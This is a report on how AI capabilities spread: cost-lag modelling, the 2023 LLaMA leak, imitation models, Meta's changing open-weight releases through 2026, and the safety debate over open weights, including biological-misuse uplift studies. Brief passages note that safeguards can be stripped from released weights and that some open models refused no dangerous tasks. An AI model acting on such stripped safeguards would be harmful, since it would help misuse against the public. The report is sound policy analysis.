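| Year | Cost of a 90-point model | Leader ($1 billion) | Company ($100 million) | Small group ($1 million) |
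|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| 1 | $128 million | 99 | 89 | 69 |
| 2 | $16 million | 108 | 98 | 78 |
| 3 | $2.1 million | 117 | 107 | 87 |
| 4 | $270,000 | 126 | 116 | 96 |

The company can build a 90-point model by year 2 and the small group by year 4. In year 4 the leader has a 126-point model, still 10 points ahead of the company and 30 ahead of the group. If 90 points is enough to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the group has that ability even though the leader's model is stronger. The leader's model may help with defence.

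The company is always about 13 months behind the leader, and the group about 40 months. These lags depend heavily on the rate of progress, which is assumed here to be six times a year. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1 times a year, the lags would be 2.3 years and 6.9 years. At MIRI's rate of 60 times a year, they would be about six months and 19 months. Faster progress lets followers catch up to the leader's earlier level sooner, but it doesn't reduce the leader's advantage in points.

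### What changes the result

The example keeps every budget fixed, but the leaders have been spending far more each year. Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although these sums cover more than training. If the example's leader quadrupled its budget each year and the others kept theirs constant, its advantage over the company would grow from 10 points to 22 in two years. But the leader's higher spending would not delay the spread of less advanced capabilities. A 90-point model would still cost $16 million in year 2, so the company would get one just as soon.

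A performance ceiling lets other developers catch up with the leader. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending on them achieves very little. If nothing above 110 points were useful in the example, the leader would reach that level by year 3, the company by year 4 and the group by year 6, when all three would be equal. Rapidly diminishing returns to compute would have a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may still keep its customers if switching is inconvenient, and that a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal in direct contests such as financial trading.

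Proprietary methods widen the gap because they give the leader a better f_a than everyone else. Some leaders also design their own chips, which probably gives them a better f_h. Gundlach and colleagues found that even public methods may help large developers more. For example, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, had a bigger advantage over its predecessor in larger training runs. They estimate that methods became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but perhaps only 20 times for one of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Their experiments stopped at models with 29 million weights, so the larger figure is an extrapolation. The smaller figure applies to tiny experiments. Even the $1 million group could afford far larger runs, since one about the size of GPT-3's cost $1.7 million in 2022. Gaining less from public methods is therefore likely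 to be a much bigger disadvantage for a student with one chip than for a serious follower.

The model doesn't apply when weights are released, because developers can then have capabilities they couldn't have trained for themselves. Suppose the leader publishes the weights of its 108-point language model in year 2. The small group gets that model immediately, about three years and four months before it could have trained one as good. The same would happen if someone stole the weights and shared them. But the group can still afford to train only a 78-point model that year. It can modify the model it downloaded, but it will probably have to wait for a richer developer to release a better one before it makes another large jump.

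## What did the LLaMA leak and Meta's open releases change?

In early 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA, which the company had intended only for approved researchers, leaked online. People who could never have afforded to train a model like GPT-3 could now download a better one for free. Four months earlier, Cottier had been 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

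### The leak

LLaMA was a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Developers usually tried to get the best performance from a given training budget. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (*LLaMA*, 2023) also wanted models that would be cheap to run, so they kept them small and trained them for longer, on 1 trillion to 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text. This may cost the developer more to reach a given level of performance, but everyone who runs the model afterwards saves money.

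The 13-billion-weight LLaMA model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks and could run on a single data-centre chip. The largest LLaMA was roughly level with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, but got 63% of the questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with PaLM's 69%.

In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta invited academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society to apply for access. Meta would decide case by case, partly to prevent misuse, and the licence allowed research but not commercial use. Successful applicants received the weights themselves, so access would stay restricted only if none of them passed the files on. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* mentioned Reddit comments saying that Meta had approved people without asking them much.

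On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Anyone could then download the weights. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, blamed the leak on an unknown person to whom Meta had given access. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

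Meta did not deny the leak. It asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a copy, and that copy went offline. Meta defended its approach, and *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would continue its open research.

The Center for AI Safety suggested borrowing a method from film studios, which put tracking marks in the preview copies they send to critics. A developer could hide a different mark in each copy of the weights. This might discourage researchers from leaking a model and could help the developer identify who did, but it could not recover the leaked copies.

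### A chatbot for $600

The smallest LLaMA takes up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Quantizing it to half a byte per weight shrinks it to a little over 3 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran LLaMA in this form on an ordinary laptop. Even quantized, the largest model needed about 33 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers had.

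LLaMA could continue a piece of text, but it was poor at following instructions. In mid-March, researchers at Stanford used one of OpenAI's models to write about 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them. They called the result Alpaca and said it had cost less than $600, mostly for OpenAI's service. Another academic team made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT. The team used GPT-4, by then OpenAI's best model, to grade the answers, and reported that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

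The $600 did not include the cost of LLaMA itself. Touvron and colleagues listed the hours of chip time each model took and estimated the hours for OPT-175B, Meta's earlier replica of GPT-3. Cottier put the cost of the OPT-175B run at $1.7 million, which works out to about $2.10 per hour of chip time. The table applies that price to LLaMA.

| Part of the work | Hours of chip time | Approximate cost |
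|---|---|---|
| Final training run, smallest LLaMA | 82,000 | $170,000 |
| Final training run, largest LLaMA | 1 million | $2.1 million |
| All the computing for LLaMA, over about five months | 6 to 7.5 million | $13 to $16 million |

Alpaca's developers therefore spent less than half a percent of the cost of training the smallest LLaMA once. They also needed OpenAI's model to write the examples, and OpenAI had paid to train it.

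Many people nevertheless concluded that the big companies were losing their advantage. In May 2023, someone leaked a Google engineer's internal memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The engineer argued that volunteers were improving open models faster than Google was improving its own, because they could fine-tune cheaply and build on one another's work.

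Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo took a similar view that June in the Schneier on Security essay *Open-Source LLMs*. They thought open models were giving results nearly as good as the huge ones, and pointed out that people could customise a model on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours. They concluded that governments could no longer control the technology by deciding what research to allow, because too many people in too many countries were working on it. A reader objected that only a few large companies and institutions had the computing power to develop such models. That objection was about who could make new base models, whereas Schneier and Waldo were mostly describing what people could do with existing ones.

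### Why imitation copied style more than ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether models like Alpaca and Vicuna were actually close to ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers. Their main training set contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. About 70 paid raters compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

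On tests with right and wrong answers, however, fine-tuning on the general collection of ChatGPT answers did not improve the models' factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and sometimes made them worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Base model | Before imitation | After training on general ChatGPT answers | After training on ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
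|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20% | 15% | 27% |

About 6,000 well-chosen examples thus closed more than half of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT on one narrow task. Copying ChatGPT's abilities in general was much harder. Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to pre-training, where a model acquires most of its knowledge. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data. LLaMA could pick up ChatGPT's writing style from the imitation data, but there was far too little of it to cover all of ChatGPT's knowledge. Training LLaMA to give confident answers about things it had never learned might even have made it more likely to guess.

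The models did pick up ChatGPT's style. Before imitation training, LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked about a machine learning technique, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Raters who lacked expertise or were in a hurry could easily miss these errors. GPT-4 also rated the imitation models highly when Gudibande and colleagues used it as a judge, so Vicuna's score of 90% is weak evidence that it was nearly as capable as ChatGPT.

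A larger base model helped much more than additional imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its position by pre-training a powerful model, but that one that relied on a public model and its own fine-tuning data was easier to copy. The Google engineer was therefore largely right that fine-tuning gave nobody a lasting advantage, but wrong to extend this to the whole business. However, the study covered only fairly small models and simple methods, and other developers later gained much more from training on the outputs of stronger models.

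### Control failed, but entry stayed expensive

The leak was clear evidence against the claim that a few projects can keep what they build from spreading. Meta had wanted to choose who could use LLaMA, but it lost that choice in about a week. Its licence and takedown requests could make it harder for companies to use LLaMA openly, but they did little to stop people from running it at home.

It is less clear how far this applies to other developers. Meta had sent the weights to many people outside the company, any one of whom could leak them. OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3 only through its own service, so a thief would have had to break into its systems or get help from an employee. The leak is a strong reason not to expect weights to stay private after a developer has shared them widely, but it is little evidence of how well a developer can guard weights that never leave its own computers.

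LLaMA was also some way behind the best models of its day. The largest LLaMA model, after Meta fine-tuned it to follow instructions, scored 69% on MMLU, while one of OpenAI's existing models scored 77%. OpenAI released GPT-4, which was better still, eleven days after the leak.

The leak and Meta's open releases did little to weaken the entry claim, that only a few projects can reach the frontier. LLaMA's training data was public, and Touvron and colleagues had described their method in detail, but a competitor with the leaked weights would still have had to pay for a new training run to build a much better base model. The volunteers who improved LLaMA mostly had to wait for a rich developer to publish such a model.

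### Why Meta gave its models away

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion weights, and this time anyone could download it after accepting the licence. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes both base models and versions fine-tuned for conversation. The licence allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which mainly affected Meta's largest rivals.

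A year later came Llama 3.1 405B, named after its 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per weight per token gives

6 × (405 billion) × (15 trillion) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or more than sixty times the training compute of the largest LLaMA. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put models of this period on a scale based on four benchmarks, where a model that had the best result on all four would score 100. Llama 2 scored 40, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, not far below the 96 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released two months before. Very few organisations could have paid for such a training run, but anyone could now have the result.

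Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, explained its open releases in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1. His business argument depended on Meta earning its money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their models, so a free alternative threatened their income much more than Meta's.

Suppose a company charges $10 for an amount of text that costs its model $3 to produce. If a free model is nearly as good and costs about as much to run, a hosting firm can offer the same amount for $4. The company must then lower its price or stay clearly better, and a lower price leaves it less money for training its next model. Meta loses no sales because it wasn't selling text from its models.

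Meta also needed good models for its own products. Zuckerberg complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor for AI in the same way. If many developers used Llama, they would write software for it and find ways to run it more cheaply, and Meta could use their improvements.

A company that gives away its best model also helps its competitors. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes Zuckerberg's answer that, in such a competitive field, publishing a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". He was assuming that the lag claim is false, at least for Meta, since a developer far ahead of everyone else would be giving away a large advantage. This was reasonable in 2024, when Meta was still slightly behind the leaders.

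His safety argument was that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold criminals in check. This is plausible for some dangers. A bank that can run a thousand copies of a model to search its software for flaws has an advantage over a thief who can run one. But extra computing power is less useful if the thief needs only one flaw and the bank takes months to repair each one. It is also less useful against a biological weapon, because people would need vaccines and protective equipment. Some AI safety researchers criticised Meta's releases for such reasons.

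Zuckerberg also argued that secrecy would not keep weights from foreign governments, since most technology companies were poor at stopping spies. If he was right, that is further evidence against the control claim. It supports publishing less strongly, because a government that steals a model may keep it to itself, while a published model is available to every government and criminal.

He also had a political reason. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that open source would keep power from being concentrated in a small number of companies. So Meta was deliberately working against a world in which only a few projects mattered, although it was one of the few companies rich enough to run one of them.

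### Meta closes its best models, then opens one

Llama 4 followed in April 2025, again with open weights, and disappointed many people. Cloutier and colleagues blame it for ending the enthusiasm for open models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had created that January. Critics accused Meta of training a model on the questions used to test it, which a Meta executive denied (Fortune, 2026). In July, Zuckerberg wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The company would still publish some of its work, but Engadget thought he was preparing people for a less open Meta.

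Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June 2025, and the division spent the next nine months rebuilding the company's AI software. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the resulting model on 8 April 2026. People could use Muse Spark in Meta's apps, and selected partners could try it in their own software, but nobody outside Meta could download it. Meta said only that it hoped to open-source future versions. Fortune (2026) pointed out that these restrictions made Muse Spark even more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold.

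Meta had also started selling access to its models by August. The discounts listed in DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* imply that Muse Spark 1.2 normally cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Customers could pay far less if they let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's replies. The business argument of 2024 was now weaker, because a customer who ran a free copy of Muse Spark elsewhere would give Meta neither money nor data.

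Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* predicted in July that Meta was unlikely to open its new Muse Spark models soon, because investors wanted a return on the enormous cost of training and free models would make that harder. Zuckerberg had just defended open models in the Wall Street Journal, and Meta had joined Nvidia and Microsoft in asking the US government not to restrict them too early. The article dismissed this as empty talk from a company that had largely given up on open models.

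Within two weeks, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open-source AI. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) reports that Zuckerberg again argued against leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world, since Chinese ones were getting close to the American frontier, and he asked the government to remove obstacles for American developers. Nolan adds that Meta had a commercial reason too, since its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic and openness could set the company apart.

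On the same day, 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that could run on a laptop. Meta had trained it by distillation from Muse Spark. It came under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell what they download. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, preferred this to the older Llama licences. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) offers the weights in a form ready for llama.cpp, the program Gerganov wrote for the leaked LLaMA.

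Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, and did so on 15 October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The model has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) cites Apple's figure of more than 36 tokens per second on four linked Macs, which is faster than most people read. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes free software for training the model further.

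Meta had released Muse Wonder three days before, and it acknowledged that Muse Spark Open was less capable than Wonder. AiSeek counts Muse Spark Open as the second open-weight Muse model, after Glimmer, so Meta had not released Wonder's weights.

| Model | Release | Who could download the weights by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Anyone |
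| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Anyone |
| Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 | April and July 2026 | Nobody outside Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Anyone, from 15 October |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Nobody outside Meta |

### Relying on one company

Between July 2025 and October 2026, Meta went from publishing its best models to withholding them, and then to publishing one shortly after releasing a better one. Its finances, competitive position and leader's opinions all changed in that time, and no law or agreement required it to publish or withhold its models. Businesses that had built products on Llama could keep the models they had already downloaded, but couldn't be sure Meta would publish a successor.

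People who wanted to slow the spread of AI could not rely on Meta's decisions about what to release. In the spring of 2023, persuading Meta to keep LLaMA in-house would probably have made a large difference, because Alpaca, Vicuna and many other open models started from its weights. That fits the assumption that only a few projects would matter, since one company held much of the power to decide what everyone else could download. But when Meta closed its best models in April 2026, other developers kept releasing open ones. Fast Company Middle East found that summer that startups and large businesses were using Chinese open models for most of their AI work and keeping closed American models for the hardest jobs.

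## How did AI safety researchers respond to open weights in 2023 and 2024?

Meta's releases divided people who worked on AI safety. Many wanted developers to keep the weights of their most capable models private. Others thought the existing models were harmless, or worried more about a few companies controlling AI. Both sides largely accepted that only a few projects could afford to build the most capable models.

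### The case for restriction

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) agreed that publishing AI models had so far done more good than harm. But they worried that developers would probably soon build models that might help people make biological weapons or attack power grids. They avoided the word "frontier" because a model that can do such things is still dangerous after better ones are built.

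Supporters of openness often pointed to open-source software, where publishing the code usually helps defenders. Outsiders find a flaw, the developer fixes it, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Seger and colleagues thought AI models would be different, because developers don't understand a model's inner workings well enough to fix every flaw cleanly, and users may not want the fix. A software update normally protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model tends to remove an ability, so anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version. Researchers have also found that a model's safeguards against misuse do not reliably hold once its weights are released.

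Seger and colleagues proposed other ways to get the benefits of openness. Developers could give independent auditors private access, release a model in stages as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, or pay members of the public who reported dangerous model behaviour. Governments could require licences or make developers liable for harm. Seger and colleagues argued that some models should stay closed "at least initially", until society was better prepared for them. These proposals would let outsiders study a model, but many supporters of openness objected to having anyone decide which outsiders got access.

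On 29 September 2023, about ten weeks after Meta released Llama 2, protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco office. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) names Holly Elmore as the organiser and reports that the main demand was for Meta to stop publishing weights. The protesters called this practice "irreversible proliferation". beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, a repost of a magazine report, adds that others saw openness as the only way to make the technology trustworthy.

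Even people who shared Elmore's worries disagreed about the protest. One reader of the announcement, *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, expected the existing Llama models to do more good than harm. This reader feared that calling them unsafe would make safety researchers look like alarmists when dangerous models arrived. Another planned to attend despite vaguely opposing attempts to stop AI development, because a single biological attack could outweigh all the good that Meta's releases had done. A third thought Meta was the wrong target, since three other companies were trying much harder to build extremely powerful AI.

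### The case for openness

A month later, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter that eventually collected 1,821 signatures. The statement accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. It said public scrutiny made technology safer, and called the belief that only tight corporate control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

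Some of the signatories had a commercial interest in openness, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Arthur Mensch, who ran Mistral. Many others had no such interest, including the journalist Maria Ressa and Bruce Schneier, who had argued in June that governments could no longer control the technology by restricting research. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped reproduce GPT-2 in 2019, also signed. The letter left room for some restrictions, because the signatories said they held different views on how developers should release open models.

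Kapoor and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explained the worry about power in more detail. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, even when millions of people depend on it. With an open-weight model, other people can make different choices. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on it years later, whereas companies regularly withdraw closed models. If most software relies on the same few models, a single flaw can affect all of it at once.

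Kapoor and colleagues argued that openness spreads decisions about how people use models much more than it spreads the ability to build them. They did not expect open weights to end the dominance of large companies, because training Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices, too much for most organisations, and publishing weights does not reduce concentration among chip makers.

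### Marginal risk

Much of the later debate focused on marginal risk, the danger a technology adds to what people can already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues put this concept at the centre of their analysis.

Suppose 100 people look for some piece of dangerous information, and 60 find it with a search engine and a library. Another 100 similar people also have an open-weight model, and 63 find it. Although 63% succeed with the model, it adds only three percentage points. If 62 would have found it if they had a closed model instead, publishing the weights adds only one point.

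To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues recommended describing the threat and the people behind it, then working out how large the risk was before open models and how well existing defences dealt with it. The analyst would then look for evidence that open models increased the risk, consider how defenders might adapt, and state any remaining assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, though their conclusions were not necessarily wrong.

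"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to that from existing technology, in two examples. It assessed the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. It assessed the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent as considerable, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce, victims had already suffered, and the models were small enough to run on a phone. Considering marginal risk therefore doesn't always favor openness.

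The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% and each new release adds 0.1 percentage points, no single release looks important, but after twenty releases the chance is 3%. An analyst who always compares a new model with the previous one will miss this cumulative increase. Kapoor and colleagues also left out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, which they called speculative. Many safety researchers worried most about those scenarios, so the two sides were often discussing different dangers.

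### The evidence on biological misuse

The dispute was sharpest over biological weapons. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at MIT in which 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, spent one to three hours trying to find out how someone might obtain a dangerous virus. They questioned two versions of Llama 2. The standard version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while a version without safeguards nearly always tried to answer.

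None of the participants gathered all the information they would have needed, although one came close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were. They wanted the law to make developers liable for catastrophic misuse.

Critics pointed out that the exercise had no comparison group attempting the same task with only the internet. The exercise showed that removing the safeguards made the model more willing to help, but it couldn't measure marginal risk, meaning how much more the participants learned with Llama 2 than they would have found without it. One of the researchers later accepted this criticism and agreed that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the danger from non-experts. The researcher still expected future models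 to do so, because they would be like cheap expert tutors.

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay on an online forum, reviewed every source on biological risk that Seger and colleagues had cited. It argued that banning open models is justified only if they provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and if a lack of that information is what stops people from making weapons. Physics textbooks are legal, for example, because the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting the uranium. The essay found no good evidence on either point. It gave some weight to Anthropic's statements about its own tests, but outsiders could not see the data.

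Two studies in January 2024 did include comparison groups. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes both. In one, RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 teams of three people plan a biological attack. All the teams could use the internet, and some also had a chatbot. The plans made with chatbots were not significantly better, and none seemed likely to succeed. An extra team with long experience of language models scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams, so the researchers concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

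In the other study, OpenAI gave 100 biology experts and students access to the internet, and gave a random half of them GPT-4 as well. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers and calls the effect too small to be conclusive.

Critics disputed OpenAI's statistics. If researchers make ten independent comparisons and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. They can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from every comparison, but that makes them more likely to miss a real effect. OpenAI made such a correction, and according to Walsh, the results would have been statistically significant without it.

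Both studies were also small, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They tested whether people could find information or write a plan, not whether they could carry one out. They are decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not make a dramatic difference, but weak evidence about later models.

Newer results are more worrying. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users towards such weapons. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, compared non-experts who had AI with others who had only internet search, a comparison group that the 2023 exercise lacked. Those with AI did consistently better on computer-based biology tasks and beat trained experts on several tests, and the models' refusals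 did little to limit them.

Working in a laboratory also takes practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people attempted a complex but common research procedure. The study counts AI assistance as real uplift only if a novice can then do the work competently. So far, AI seems to help novices much less in the laboratory than at a computer, partly because they struggle with the equipment and don't notice when the model is wrong. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. A model that barely helps a complete beginner might still be valuable to someone with half the necessary training.

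### Washington watches and California vetoes

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The following March, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the department to urge the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of these models.

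The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its report on open weights in July 2024. Based on marginal risk, the report concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the weights of existing models but could not rule out restrictions on later ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to act. This was close to what Kapoor and colleagues had wanted, though it left room for the restrictions that Seger and colleagues expected to be necessary.

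The plan depended on continued government monitoring. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. That July, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models.

California came closer to regulating them. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Even Llama 3.1 405B took less than half that much compute, so the bill would not have covered it.

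The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down, which nobody can do to copies on other people's computers. Wiener narrowed this to copies under the developer's control. Opponents still feared that companies would stop publishing weights if they might be liable for what strangers did with them. By that July, when Zuckerberg published his essay on open source, open-source advocates were strongly resisting efforts to regulate AI, Time reported.

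Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, supported the bill, while LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it. Meta opposed it too, but so did Google and OpenAI, which kept their best models closed, so the dispute was not only about open weights. After late amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism, especially as the cost of any given capability keeps falling. But open developers had already objected to SB 1047, and a law that also covered smaller models would have affected many more of them.

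### How the predictions turned out

Seger and colleagues quoted a 2023 forecast from Anthropic that can now be tested. The company said models without safeguards could help people misuse biology, but that the effect was probably still small. It thought serious risks might arrive "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more".

By late 2026, the forecast looks roughly right about model capabilities, but its predictions about how people would use them are still unconfirmed. Scale Labs found a clear advantage on computer tasks, and open models have followed closely behind closed ones. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber and biology tasks, and refused none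 of the dangerous tasks. Anthropic's model refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

However, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, and no biological attack has since been publicly traced to one. They warn against treating this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, because it makes very high estimates of the danger less plausible. But if the chance of an attack were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of three years without one.

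Seger and colleagues also expected weights to leak frequently, but leaks have mattered much less than deliberate releases, such as those of Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3. The protesters' fears have held up better than their strategy, because a promise from Meta would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3.

On the other side, Kapoor and colleagues had said that their low estimate of the risk from open models finding software flaws assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That was reasonable in February 2024, when they knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models this way. Models are now far better at finding flaws, so the estimate needs redoing. Signatories of Mozilla's letter can point to Hugging Face's successful use of GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop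 one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

The signatories had also hoped that openness would help new developers enter the field. It has helped people use and adapt models much more than build their own. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the right chips. For most other countries, adapting someone else's open model is the most realistic way to have their own.

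Many people on both sides have since moved away from a simple choice between open and closed weights. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model's weights only after showing that they can manage its risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. This proposal keeps much of what Seger and colleagues proposed, but it needs standards that developers in different countries accept, and none existed when they wrote.

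Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, unmonitored software and foreign suppliers. He would rather build checks into the chips that run the models, overseen by an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He acknowledges that older chips without such checks would remain in use and that the checks could threaten civil liberties.

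Companies' approaches to open weights have also shifted. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's main complaint about open weights has changed from intellectual property theft to safety. Mistral, which publishes many of its models, has released an optional filter that screens text and images for harmful content. The White House has introduced voluntary cyber risk reviews for certain closed frontier models, but they reportedly do not yet cover open ones.

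## What did DeepSeek and later Chinese developers show?

On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, published the weights of its V3 model and reported that the training run had cost less than $6 million. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, which reasoned through problems step by step and did about as well as o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI was then selling. Within a week DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, which *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls the biggest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history.

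### A large model that uses few of its weights

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of the weights belong to blocks called experts, so the design is called a mixture of experts. Most layers have 256 experts to choose from, plus one that processes every token. A short calculation scores the 256 for each token, and the 8 with the highest scores process it. The model can therefore store a great deal without using all of it for every token.

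The rule of six operations per weight per token counts only the weights in use:

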